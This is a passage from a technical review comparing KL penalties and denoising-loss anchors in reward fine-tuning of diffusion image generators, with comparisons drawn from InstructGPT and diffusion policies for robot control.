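All probabilities must be positive, so $\mu$ must exceed the highest value of $r/\beta$ in the data. The sum of the probabilities grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches that value from above and falls towards zero as $\mu$ increases, so exactly one value of $\mu$ makes the sum equal to 1. This $\mu$ generally has no simple formula. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derive the same result.

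An image that never occurs in the data, so that $q(x) = 0$, needs separate treatment. Each extra unit of probability on it is worth $r(x)/\beta$, however much it already has. If this exceeds the $\mu$ found without the image, moving probability to it improves the objective. At the optimum, $\mu$ then equals $r(x)/\beta$, and the image gets the probability not assigned to other images.

### A worked example

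Suppose the data contains only three types of image, and the rarest has the highest reward of the three. A fourth type never occurs in the data, but the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 5. With $\beta = 1$, the optima are as follows.

| Image type | Share of the data | Reward | KL penalty | Mixed objective, first three types only | Mixed objective, all four types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
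| Common | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Uncommon | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Absent from the data | 0 | 5 | 0 | – | 0.78 |

For the KL penalty, the weights before normalization are 0.70, $0.25e \approx 0.68$ and $0.05e^2 \approx 0.37$. Dividing each by their sum, 1.75, gives the shares in the table. The fourth type has a weight of $0 \times e^5 = 0$.

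Without the fourth type, $\mu$ is about 2.11 for the mixed objective. Adding the fourth type raises $\mu$ to 5, and the other three types then receive probabilities of $0.70/5$, $0.25/4$ and $0.05/3$, which add up to about 0.22. The remaining 78% of the generator's output is images of the fourth type, which are unlike anything in the data.

The forward KL permits this because it only measures how much probability the model still gives to real images. If a model moves a fraction $m$ of its output to absent images and keeps the proportions among the rest, the forward KL is $-\log(1-m)$. This is 0.69 when the model moves half of its output and 2.3 when it moves 90%, which a high enough reward can easily outweigh. By contrast, the reverse KL is infinite as soon as the model gives any probability to an image that the reference model can't produce. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with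 Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes the same contrast for general decision problems. It shows that when some actions are missing from the reference distribution, the available data may not determine the best policy under the forward KL alone.

An exact zero is unrealistic for a diffusion model because its sampler adds Gaussian noise, which gives every possible image at least a tiny probability density. If the fourth type instead has a share of one in a million, the mixed objective still gives it a share of 0.78, while the KL penalty gives it less than 0.0001. This protection weakens as $\beta$ falls. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential factor for a reward of 5 is $e^{50}$, and the fourth type makes up almost all of the output under the KL penalty as well. An exact KL penalty therefore protects against blind spots in the reward only if the penalty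 is strong or the reference model makes such images extremely unlikely.

### Why the forward KL does not guarantee variety

Textbooks often call the forward KL "mass covering" and the reverse KL "mode seeking". The terms come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to data with two clusters. Minimizing the forward KL stretches the curve over both clusters, while minimizing the reverse KL places it on one. This suggests that the mixed objective should preserve more variety than a KL penalty.

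GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, in small simulations, they found that a flexible model fits both clusters well with either divergence, so the contrast depends on the model being too simple for its target. Modern image generators are far more flexible than a bell curve. Second, maximizing reward with a reverse KL penalty is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to $p^*$, as shown above, but they prove that for arbitrary rewards, maximizing reward with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimizing the forward KL to any fixed distribution. The usual intuition about the forward KL therefore doesn't carry over to the combined objective.

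The first three image types in the example illustrate this. The rare type, which has the highest reward, makes up 44% of the output under the mixed objective but only 21% under the KL penalty, so the forward KL concentrates the output more at the same temperature. The comparison reverses at $\beta = 0.1$, where the reward has more influence. The rare type then makes up 99.98% of the output under the KL penalty and 94% under the mixed objective, while the common type falls to about 3 images in 100 million under the KL penalty but only to 3.5% under the mixed objective. This happens because a lower-reward type's share falls exponentially in $1/\beta$ under the KL penalty but only roughly in proportion to $\beta$ under the mixed objective. So the forward KL preserves some coverage of the data when the reward is strong, provided that no image absent from the data has a very high reward.

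Both objectives can still produce collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that, with $\beta = 0.001$, a reward advantage of just 0.1 makes one of two initially equal outputs about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other under the KL optimum. For the forward KL, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a condition under which the best option takes nearly everything. If the best option has a share $q_o$ in the reference distribution and leads the next best by a reward of $\Delta$, it receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the output whenever

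$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} \ge \frac{1 - q_o}{\epsilon}$$

In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, this guarantees the rare type at least 90.5%, reasonably close to the actual 94%. (Here $\epsilon$ is a small probability and not noise.)

When two images have the same reward, both formulas preserve the ratio of their original probabilities, whatever the value of $\beta$. If a generator draws female nurses 15 times as often as male nurses, and the reward model scores both equally, neither objective changes that ratio. With a KL penalty and unequal rewards, there is one value of $\beta$ at which a common image with a lower reward and a rare image with a higher reward become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated problem with rewards of 0.75 and 1, for which the formula predicts equal probabilities at $\beta \approx 0.132$. The preferred output changed between $\beta = 0.15$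 and $\beta = 0.10$, as predicted.

Their own remedy changes the reward instead of the divergence. It raises the reward of good but rare outputs by just enough to make all outputs above a quality threshold equally likely at the optimum. They report that this works with both forward and reverse KL in language models and in models that design molecules. The method requires the reference model's log-probability for each output, which diffusion models don't provide directly, so using it for images would require an approximation.

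### DDRL's theorem and the algorithm in use

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* acknowledges the problem with simply replacing the reverse KL by the forward KL, and cites GX-Chen and colleagues for the resulting optimum. Its solution is to transform the reward first. In place of $r/\beta$, the theoretical version of DDRL maximizes the average of

$$-\exp\!\left(-\frac{r(x) - R_0}{\beta}\right), \qquad R_0 = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_q\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

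minus the forward KL. The constant $R_0$ is a kind of average reward in which high scores count for more. Theorem 3.1 states that the optimum is then $p(x) \propto q(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, the same as with an exact KL penalty, except that $q$ can be the distribution of real data.

The proof repeats the derivation above with the transformed reward. The condition for the optimum becomes

$$p(x) = \frac{q(x)}{\mu + \exp\!\big(-(r(x)-R_0)/\beta\big)}$$

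With $\mu = 0$ this simplifies to $q(x)\exp((r(x)-R_0)/\beta)$. The definition of $R_0$ makes these probabilities add up to 1, so $\mu = 0$ is the right value. The proof applies this to complete noising paths and then sums over the intermediate noisy images, which gives the same formula for finished images. The second part of the proof derives the link between the forward KL and the correctly weighted denoising loss.

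In the worked example, $R_0$ is 0.56, and the transformed rewards of the four types are −1.75, −0.64, −0.24 and −0.01. Dividing each type's share of the data by the size of its transformed reward gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 for the first three types, as with the KL penalty. The fourth type also returns to zero. At this optimum, the marginal value of extra probability is exactly $\mu = 0$ for each of the first three types and −0.01 for the fourth. Because the transformed reward is always negative, the fourth type's marginal value is negative however high its original score is. The transformation compresses high scores. Raising the reward from 2 to 5 adds only about 0.23 to the transformed reward, while raising it from 0 to 1 adds 1.11.

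The theorem doesn't cover the algorithm used in the experiments, because that algorithm omits both this transformation and the noise-level weights. According to *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, leaving out the transformation keeps the scale of the rewards consistent and comparable with the baselines. But the resulting objective is much closer to the plain mixed objective that the method was meant to correct.

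Unlike the plain mixed objective, the algorithm divides each reward by the standard deviation within the group of rollouts. This weakens the rewards when scores within a group vary widely, but it doesn't remove the incentive to generate types absent from the data. With very large groups and the correct noise weights, training on the worked example would settle with 0.49 of the output on the absent type instead of 0.78.

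Restoring the transformation would be difficult at the published settings. The video runs used $\beta = 0.01$ and standardized scores, so a rollout one standard deviation below its group's average would have a transformed reward of $-e^{100}$, or about $-10^{43}$, and a single poor rollout would dominate the update. The transformation is almost a straight line when rewards vary by much less than $\beta$, so omitting it would make little difference in that case, but the rewards in these runs varied far more.

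### Is the reference model unreliable away from the data?

The DDRL paper also gives a practical argument for using data that doesn't depend on the theorem. It argues that during reward fine-tuning, the model's rollouts move towards noisy images unlike any in the reference model's training. The reference model's predictions there may be poor, so a penalty based on them is unreliable where the model needs correction. The divergence at each step can be small even as the total shift becomes large. Noised anchor data, however, stay in the region where the reference model was trained.

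The first claim, that rollouts leave the familiar region, is plausible. Beltran-Velez and colleagues describe the same problem in generators trained without a reward, where an early error leads to unfamiliar noisy images and further errors accumulate. The problem should be greatest in the later steps of sampling. In the early steps, strong noise makes good and bad images look much alike, so the reference model has effectively trained on both.

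The full KL penalty, summed over all steps, measures how far the tuned model's sampling process is from the reference model's, even where the reference model predicts badly, so it is less clear that poor predictions make the penalty unreliable. To reach a strange noisy image that the reference model almost never produces, the tuned model must deviate from it at some earlier step and incur a penalty there. Both models may then make the same poor prediction, which adds no further penalty, but the earlier penalty still counts towards the total. The penalty cannot distinguish a good deviation from a bad one, or correct faults that the reference model already has.

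Implementations can still weaken the penalty in the way DDRL's developers describe. Policy-gradient code usually treats $x_t$ as fixed when it computes the gradient of a step's penalty, so an early step that leads the rollout towards a region of high divergence receives no gradient for the divergence at later steps. This error in the gradient estimate could be corrected without anchor data, for instance by subtracting a rollout's total divergence from its reward.

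The direct evidence in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* comes from a Flow-GRPO run with $\beta = 0.1$, ten times the strength used in the main comparison. The KL divergence levelled off around the middle of training, but a later checkpoint produced videos with unrealistic noise textures. A stable KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee good videos. The run doesn't establish whether the reference model's predictions were at fault, because their accuracy on the rollouts wasn't measured. A stable divergence can also be large, and even a correctly measured one can allow serious faults. For example, if the reference model produces noise textures in one video in a million, a tuned model with a KL divergence of 2 could produce them in up to 18% of its videos.

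Checking the explanation directly would require noisy images with a known correct prediction. The data at least define the ideal prediction for noised data, but a rollout that has left the data has no clean original to compare with. A more feasible test would keep the reference model's prediction as the target but measure the gap on noised anchor images instead of rollouts. If this worked as well as the denoising loss, where the gap is measured would matter more than the target. If it did no better than an ordinary KL penalty, any advantage would more likely come from the information in the data.

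### What the denoising loss must rely on

The denoising loss is computed only on noised anchor data, which includes none of the strange noisy images, so it cannot directly penalize what the model does on those or any other inputs outside that data. This weakens the remaining claim, that the denoising loss supplies the correction the KL penalty lacks. If the KL penalty is weak on the strange images because the reference model was not trained on them, the denoising loss has at least as serious a weakness, because it does not measure the model's predictions there.

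Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove that for any positive error on noised data, however small, there is a model that stays within that error at every noise level yet produces almost only low-reward images. In their construction, a small early error moves the sampling path into regions away from the data, where the model can behave arbitrarily badly. This is a worst case, and it applies to the deterministic sampler that many generators use after training. With the matching stochastic sampler, the denoising loss with its theoretical weights does bound the forward KL, and a forward KL close to zero means that little of the output can fall outside the data. But this guarantee requires the gap, summed over all pixels and steps, to be very small, and it requires the theoretical weights, which most practical training omits.

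Under smoothness assumptions, the same authors obtain a bound for the deterministic sampler too. If the model's velocity differs from the ideal velocity by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the average reward of its images differs from that of real images by at most

$$\varepsilon\, L_r\, \frac{e^{L_v}-1}{L_v}$$

$L_v$ is how quickly the ideal velocity changes between neighbouring noisy images, and $L_r$ is how quickly the reward changes between neighbouring finished images. $L_r$ can be very large for the qualities people care about, because a few edge pixels can determine whether a hand looks right. The denoising loss gives an error in those pixels the same weight as an error of the same size in a cloud.

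An experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5 supports this concern. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tuned one copy on ImageReward, then trained another copy to denoise images the first had generated. The second copy's reward stopped rising well below the first's, although its training images had all the properties the first had learned. If the denoising loss transmits such properties poorly on its own, it may also be slow to restore them when a reward term damages them.

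Their alternative brings data into reward fine-tuning through the reward. They train a classifier on features from a pretrained vision network to distinguish real images from the base model's images. The classifier's output estimates $\log(q/p_{\text{ref}})$, which they use as the reward, along with a KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$ and a perfect estimate, the KL optimum is $p_{\text{ref}} \times q/p_{\text{ref}} = q$, the data distribution. For SiT, an image generator, this lowered FID from 9.38 to 2.62 without guidance. The method evaluates the model's own samples but still uses information from real images, so fine-tuning with a KL penalty can also draw on the data. However, it can only correct differences that appear in the chosen features.

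The denoising loss can still protect rollouts indirectly, because one network makes all the predictions. A change in the weights that adds noise textures to rollouts will probably also disturb predictions on noised photographs, which the denoising loss penalizes. DDRL's developers report that when a checkpoint's denoising loss had risen by more than 10%, most of its output showed reward hacking, so damage to rollouts tended to appear on anchor data too. Such a modest rise can be serious because, as the decomposition shows, part of the loss is irreducible noise. If that part made up 90% of the original loss, a 10% rise means that the squared gap to the ideal prediction has doubled. The observation doesn't establish that a model with a stable denoising loss is free of reward hacking.

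How far this protection extends depends on which noise levels the denoising loss covers. Suppose a generator has begun to produce the absent type from the worked example. It can still predict correctly on a lightly noised photograph, which clearly shows one of the other types. On a heavily noised photograph the type is uncertain, and the generator's prediction shifts towards the absent type, so the denoising loss rises mainly at high noise levels. An anchor restricted to low noise levels to preserve texture would therefore miss a change in the kinds of image the generator produces.

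Limited training is the other safeguard. The optimum with 78% absent images assumes unlimited training, while DDRL's main video runs stopped after 128 updates and its longer ones after 256. A policy gradient can also reinforce only outputs that the model has generated. With 16 prompts per update and eight rollouts per prompt, 256 updates produce 32,768 videos. A type of video with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear among them. The model can still reach such output gradually, through intermediate videos with slightly higher rewards, but this takes time.

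Over short runs, the direction of the KL may matter little, because the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when two distributions are close. A small change $\delta$ in the model's weights changes its prediction by about $J\delta$, so both methods penalize the average of $\|J\delta\|^2$, one over noised anchor data and the other over rollouts. If the reference model generated the anchor data and reproduces them accurately, the two sets of noisy images are almost the same at the beginning, and so are the expected penalties once noise levels are weighted the same way. An early advantage for the denoising loss would then have to come from better data, different noise weighting or different tuning. Where the penalty is measured can make a large difference only after the model has moved some distance, and by then the mixed objective's incentive to leave the data has also had more time to act.

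## Comparisons in language models and robot control

Image researchers borrowed the idea of continuing the original training during reward updates from work on language models, where OpenAI compared it with a stronger KL penalty. In robot control, researchers have trained diffusion models on recorded actions and a reward together, and one group compared the two directions of the KL divergence. Researchers in both fields measure damage differently from image researchers, so their results apply only partly to image generators.

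### InstructGPT's objective

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They first trained each on answers that people had written, which gave a supervised model $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$. They then used PPO, a policy-gradient method, to raise the score $r$ of a reward model based on human rankings. The full method, called PPO-ptx, maximizes

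$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi_\phi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi(x)\right]$$

In the first expectation, $x$ is a customer's prompt and $y$ is the model's answer. The logarithm averages to the reverse KL from the supervised model, weighted by $\beta = 0.02$. The second expectation is the average log-probability of ordinary text from GPT-3's training data, weighted by $\gamma = 27.8$, and is the counterpart of the denoising loss. InstructGPT therefore uses both remedies, the KL penalty and the original training loss.

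The team used eight pretraining examples for every generated answer and added the two gradients together before each update. This doubled the training time. With only four examples per answer, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, preliminary runs received better human ratings but took several times as long.

### What the pretraining term repaired

PPO with only a KL penalty made GPT-3 worse at several standard language tests. The table gives scores for the largest model when the prompt included a few worked examples.

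| Test | GPT-3 | PPO with KL penalty only | PPO-ptx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The repair was less complete without worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 then scored 27.5, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2.

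Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining term by varying each coefficient on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Setting the pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ to 20 or more restored performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. The reward fell as $\gamma$ rose, but only slightly at a value that restored performance on both tests, and human ratings hardly depended on $\gamma$. They then removed the pretraining term and raised the KL coefficient $\beta$ as far as 2.0, 100 times its usual value. Performance didn't fully recover on either test, and the reward dropped sharply. The reference model in this sweep was the original GPT-3, but using the model from the start of PPO gave similar results, so the choice of reference doesn't explain the failure.

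The pretraining term had drawbacks that these sweeps don't measure. It lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the standard TruthfulQA prompt, the largest model gave truthful and informative answers 75% of the time after PPO and 69% after PPO-ptx. For the smallest model, the figure fell from 52% to 29%. This is probably because web text repeats many of these misconceptions, so continued training on it brings some of them back, much as faulty anchor images can work against a reward.

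The protection also weakened as training continued. When the team trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

The InstructGPT results don't support dropping the KL penalty, which ReFL and DDRL both do. Even with the pretraining term, people rated the answers poorly when the KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0 or 2, and the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02. In these experiments, the pretraining term preserved old skills, but good answers also required a moderate KL penalty.

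### How much of this applies to images

The KL penalty applies to answers to customers' prompts, and more than 96% of the instruction data was in English. A weight change can damage French translation while barely altering those answers or increasing the penalty. Pretraining text covers many more kinds of writing, so the same damage is more likely to raise the pretraining loss.

The usual faults of a reward-tuned image generator, such as lost texture and repeated compositions, appear in its rollouts, where a KL penalty applies, so InstructGPT's result is most relevant to abilities that the reward prompts don't exercise. For example, a generator tuned on prompts about animals might lose its ability to draw street signs, and anchor data that include street signs could prevent this.

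A language model gives the exact probability of every token (a word or part of a word), so neither term in InstructGPT's objective needs the approximations that diffusion models require. Poor probability estimates therefore can't explain why the strong KL penalty failed, which makes the failure more informative. But the pretraining term may also work better for text than the denoising loss does for images, because the usual denoising loss weights the noise levels differently from the likelihood bound.

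Image quality is also closer to the overall quality of an answer than to a score on a reading test. Adding the pretraining term made little difference to which answers people preferred. On prompts written for the original GPT-3, PPO-ptx did slightly worse than PPO at the larger model sizes. The clear benefit was in skills that the human ratings didn't measure.

### Later work on language models

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) repeats the comparison with a reward for solving mathematics problems and added text from midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that usually uses more selective data. Each KL run used a frozen copy of the base model as its reference and had 12,000 updates of 512 answers each. A stronger KL penalty reduced the damage to the model's predictions on midtraining text, but none of the penalty strengths tested matched the mixed runs on mathematics,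 text prediction and two knowledge tests (SciQ and MMLU) at once.

The KL penalty did better on some measures. In coding, weaker penalties gave higher accuracy, and the strongest gave the best coverage, which usually means the share of problems solved by at least one of several attempts. On SciQ, mixes with at least 0.5% midtraining data beat every KL penalty, but a mix with 0.2% scored slightly below the weakest penalty.

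The formula for the penalty in this study suggests that the direction of the KL was not decisive. For each generated token, the penalty is

$$e^u - u - 1$$

where $u$ is a difference between the two models' log-probabilities, clipped to limit extreme values. In the usual version, $u = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi_\theta$. If the code differentiates this expression directly, the gradient for one token is $(1 - e^u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Averaged over tokens that the current model generates, and ignoring the clipping, this equals

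$$-\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

which is the gradient of the forward KL from the reference model. If the study used this version, both methods trained the model with forward-KL gradients. They differed in the text on which they computed them and in whether the target was real text or the reference model's predictions. The advantage of mixing would then come from the data, which fits InstructGPT's result.

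*RL's Razor* (2025), a study of why fine-tuning makes models forget, reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same level of performance on the new task. For both methods, the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted the amount of forgetting. The same relationship appeared in a small network trained first on two image-classification tasks and then on only one of them. This suggests that a KL penalty should reduce forgetting, as it did in the 2026 comparison. But the small network's second stage included no old data, so that experiment doesn't test whether old data can reduce forgetting at a given KL divergence.

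*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of old data directly, though in fine-tuning on new data without a reward. Mixing in pretraining text greatly reduced forgetting and allowed a high learning rate, which otherwise increases forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier found that runs without the pretraining term diverged at learning rates above about 0.000008, while runs with it were less sensitive to the learning rate. *Forgetting in Language Models* also finds that a model can generate its own replacement for the old text. Image generators can also generate replacements for their old data, as DreamBooth and DDRL's image experiments show.

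But the source of the added data matters. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on another model's answers and on the initial model's own answers. Supervised training caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning across tasks and models. If image generators behave similarly, anchor images unlike the model's own output could themselves cause some forgetting, particularly if they come from a narrow collection.

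Some recent methods that mix supervised and reward training use the supervised loss to teach a new skill instead, by adding worked solutions to the problems that the model is learning to solve. *SRFT* (2025) adjusts the balance between the two objectives during training according to entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) shows that a simple weighted sum of the two can lower the reward. In image generation, the closest parallel is training on an anchor set of carefully chosen pictures that are better than the model's own, which can improve a generator through imitation alone.

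Developers of language models for mathematics have sometimes dropped the KL penalty. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), models with 150 million parameters performed about equally well with a KL coefficient of 0 and with the default of 0.001. Both settings led them to write nearly all their answers in the format of a single pretraining dataset. A stronger penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented this and preserved some variety. Dropping the penalty is less risky in mathematics than in image generation, because a program can check a mathematical answer, while a learned image reward can be wrong.

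### Diffusion-QL

A diffusion policy controls a robot by denoising. It takes the robot's current state $s$ and turns random noise into an action $a$, such as a set of joint forces. Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained such policies from a fixed set of recordings $D$, with no new trials during training. Their method, Diffusion-QL, minimizes

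$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta;\,D) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

The first term is the denoising loss on recorded actions. The second uses a learned network $Q$ that estimates the total future reward after an action, and its gradient passes back through all the denoising steps. $Q$ learns from the same recordings and can greatly overestimate the value of actions that are not in them. A policy that exploits these errors has much the same problem as an image generator that exploits its reward model.

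Wang and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding a KL penalty. The penalty requires explicit probabilities and a separate model that imitates the recordings, and that model's errors then distort the policy. Neither reason applies strongly to image generators, which come with a reference model and allow the KL to be computed step by step.

The team demonstrated the method on a toy problem with 10,000 recorded actions in four tight clusters, each with a different average reward. With 50 denoising steps, Diffusion-QL placed its actions in the best cluster. With two steps, a few actions still fell where there were no data. Choosing one cluster out of four is right for a robot, but an image generator that did the same would lose most of its variety. The toy problem is therefore evidence that the denoising loss can keep output realistic, but not that it preserves variety.

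Diffusion-QL also performed well on D4RL, a collection of simulated control tasks. It averaged 88.0 on nine walking and running tasks, compared with 77.6 for the best earlier method, and 69.0 on three kitchen tasks, compared with 53.3. None of the competing methods combined a diffusion policy with a KL penalty, so these gains could come from the diffusion model itself. A smaller test on three of the running tasks supports this explanation. Diffusion-QL scored 106.9, and a diffusion policy that instead had a hard limit on how far its actions could move from imitated ones scored 106.0. An older type of generative model trained with the same value term scored only 76.6.

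Two details of Diffusion-QL could be useful for images. It divides the value term by the average size of $Q$, which makes coefficients easier to compare between tasks. The right balance still varied, and tasks with a narrow set of human demonstrations needed less weight on the value term. Diffusion-QL also used the denoising loss to decide when to stop training, choosing the checkpoint with the second- or third-lowest loss. Similarly, DDRL's developers found that a 10% rise in the loss was a warning sign.

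The denoising loss is not the only standard choice in this field. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) presents the optimum of the reverse-KL objective as the basis for many later methods that use generative models.

### Forward, reverse and no KL on robot tasks

Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*. They first trained a diffusion policy to imitate recordings, then tuned it on pairs of short recordings in which a program had labelled the better one. For the tuning they used DPO, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

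Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the policy's denoising errors on the better and worse recordings, and $E_D$ its average error on the full dataset. The forward-KL version minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(-\rho\,[\,E^+ - E^- + \mu E_D - b\,]\big)$$

where $\rho$, $\mu$ and $b$ are constants. It lowers the error on better recordings relative to worse ones and keeps the overall error low. The reverse-KL version, taken from an earlier method for image generators, replaces $\mu E_D - b$ with $-(E^+_{\text{ref}} - E^-_{\text{ref}})$, computed from the frozen starting policy. The third version has neither term.

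The table shows how much each version changed the success rate on three Meta-World tasks, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects, and the average return on three D4RL running tasks. The bracketed success rates for the forward KL come from the study's main results. The other bracketed rates are estimates that assume all three versions began from the same policy.

| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL | No KL |
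| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door Open | +40% (84%) | +22% (73%) | −42% (35%) |
| Drawer Open | +47% (91%) | +7% (66%) | −74% (16%) |
| Button Press | +59% (33%) | +61% (34%) | −100% (0%) |
| Walker2d | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| Hopper | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| HalfCheetah | +15% | −45% | −101% |

The forward KL did better on five tasks, and the difference on Button Press is far smaller than the variation between runs. The forward KL may have done better because it kept the denoising errors nearly level on both better and worse recordings, whereas they rose noticeably with the reverse KL and sharply with no KL. The forward KL term trains the model to keep these errors low, so the success rates are more independent evidence.

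But the reverse-KL version differs from the KL penalty used in most reward fine-tuning. Its reference terms don't depend on the weights being trained, so they only shift the input to the logistic function. As Shan and colleagues point out, the loss can fall while the policy gets worse at denoising all the recordings, as long as it gets worse at the bad ones faster. Flow-GRPO's penalty, by contrast, depends directly on the trained weights. The comparison also gives only one result per method for each task, so it doesn't show whether the reverse KL would have done better at a different strength.

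The training pairs come entirely from the recordings, and the policy never receives a reward for a new action. It therefore can't earn high scores for output absent from the data, a risk that an image generator trained on its own rollouts faces at every update. Diffusion-QL is closer to the image generator's case because $Q$ scores the policy's own actions, but it has no matching KL experiment.

In Meta-World, the simulator determines whether the drawer is open, so the policy can't raise its success rate by exploiting mistakes in a learned score. Image researchers have no such check. They could probably detect a difference as large as the one on Drawer Open, but they would find it much harder to establish a modest loss of texture.

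## Image studies where the denoising loss is one ingredient among several

Several groups have tuned image generators with the denoising loss in the objective, but most changed other things at the same time, such as the reward method, the data or the way the model samples images. Comparisons like these show whether a complete method works. They can't show how much the denoising loss contributes, because any of the other changes could explain the result. That takes an ablation, a pair of runs that differ only in whether they include the term. Lee and colleagues published one with measurements. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, published one with sample pictures. (This group, mostly at Pinterest, is not the one that developed UniFL.)

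### Runs that remove only the denoising loss

Lee and colleagues used a reward-weighted method that trains on images the original model generated in advance. They added the sources of training data one at a time and measured the average reward on 120 test prompts and FID against COCO photographs.

| Training data | FID (lower is better) | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
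| Generated images with human labels | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| The same, plus unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus anchor data | 16.76 | 0.79 |

The last two rows differ only in the anchor data. Fine-tuning raised FID by 7.05 without the denoising loss on real images and by 2.79 with it, so the loss prevented about 60% of the increase. The reward was 0.79 in both cases, which means the anchored model did not keep its quality by learning less.

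Adding the unlabelled images, about 16,000 extra pictures from the original model, lowered FID by 5.57, more than adding the anchor data did. This comparison favours the unlabelled images because they were added first, when FID had more room to improve. Still, much of the improvement required no real images.

This pattern suggests that the main problem was repeated training on the same images. If the ablation followed the published schedule of 10,000 updates with 256 generated images each, the model saw each of its roughly 39,000 generated images about 65 times. ReFL and policy-gradient methods score newly generated images at every update, so they don't overfit in this way. Their images deteriorate mainly because training searches for images that score highly, which Lee and colleagues' method doesn't do. The measured benefit may therefore not carry over to ReFL and policy-gradient methods.

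FID also somewhat favours the anchored run. Real web images probably resemble COCO photographs more than generated pictures of green dogs do, so training on the web images could lower FID even if people saw little difference. Lee and colleagues didn't ask people to vote between the runs. They show a few samples from each, and the wolves and rabbits look more natural in the run with the anchor data.

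For each of 120 prompts, nine raters compared sets of images from the original model and the model tuned with the complete method. At least seven of the nine preferred the original model's image quality on 15% of prompts and the tuned model's on 10%. The gap widened when the original model generated 16 images per prompt and the reward model picked the best four. These selected images won on quality for 20% of prompts and the tuned model's for only 3%, although the tuned model still matched the prompts better. The denoising loss had reduced the damage to image quality, but some of the tuned model's images were still oversaturated or contained duplicated objects.

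Zhang and colleagues tested the denoising loss while tuning Stable Diffusion 2 on fresh rollouts with a policy gradient similar to DDPO's. In each iteration, they updated the model on one or more rewards and then took a step on the denoising loss, using images drawn from a set of 12 million captioned web images with high aesthetic scores. When they removed the denoising loss and trained for the same number of iterations, the generated images became grainy and less realistic.

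The evidence for this is sample pictures, with no measurements or votes. One of the prompts, "A portrait of a PR person", comes from a list of occupations the team used to test for variety in skin tone, so the runs probably used their skin-tone reward. That reward depends only on how evenly a batch of images covers four skin-tone categories, so the denoising loss is the only term that discourages grain. The denoising loss might matter less with a reward that partly measures image quality.

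Two runs with the same number of iterations may also reach different rewards. If the denoising loss slows the rise in reward, the run without it had moved further from the original model, and stopping that run earlier might have given equally clean pictures. Comparing the two runs at the same reward would settle this, as happens in Lee and colleagues' results. Neither ablation includes a KL penalty, so both test only whether the denoising loss is better than no regularization.

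In robot control, *FlowPRO* (2026) reports a clear improvement from adding a flow-matching loss on preferred actions to preference training, partly because the robot forgets fewer of its earlier skills. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compares reward training of an image generator with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. People preferred the reward-tuned images in over 70% of comparisons, for both aesthetics and image quality. This suggests that supervised training alone is a poor substitute for a good reward, but the study doesn't test the two together.

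### ReFL's human evaluation

Xu and colleagues tested ReFL on 466 prompts from real users and 90 difficult prompts from an existing benchmark. Annotators ranked the images that different models produced for each prompt. All the models started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used ImageReward as the reward. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against the original model.

| Method | Trains on real images | Real users' prompts | Benchmark prompts |
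| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReFL | Yes | 58.8% | 58.5% |
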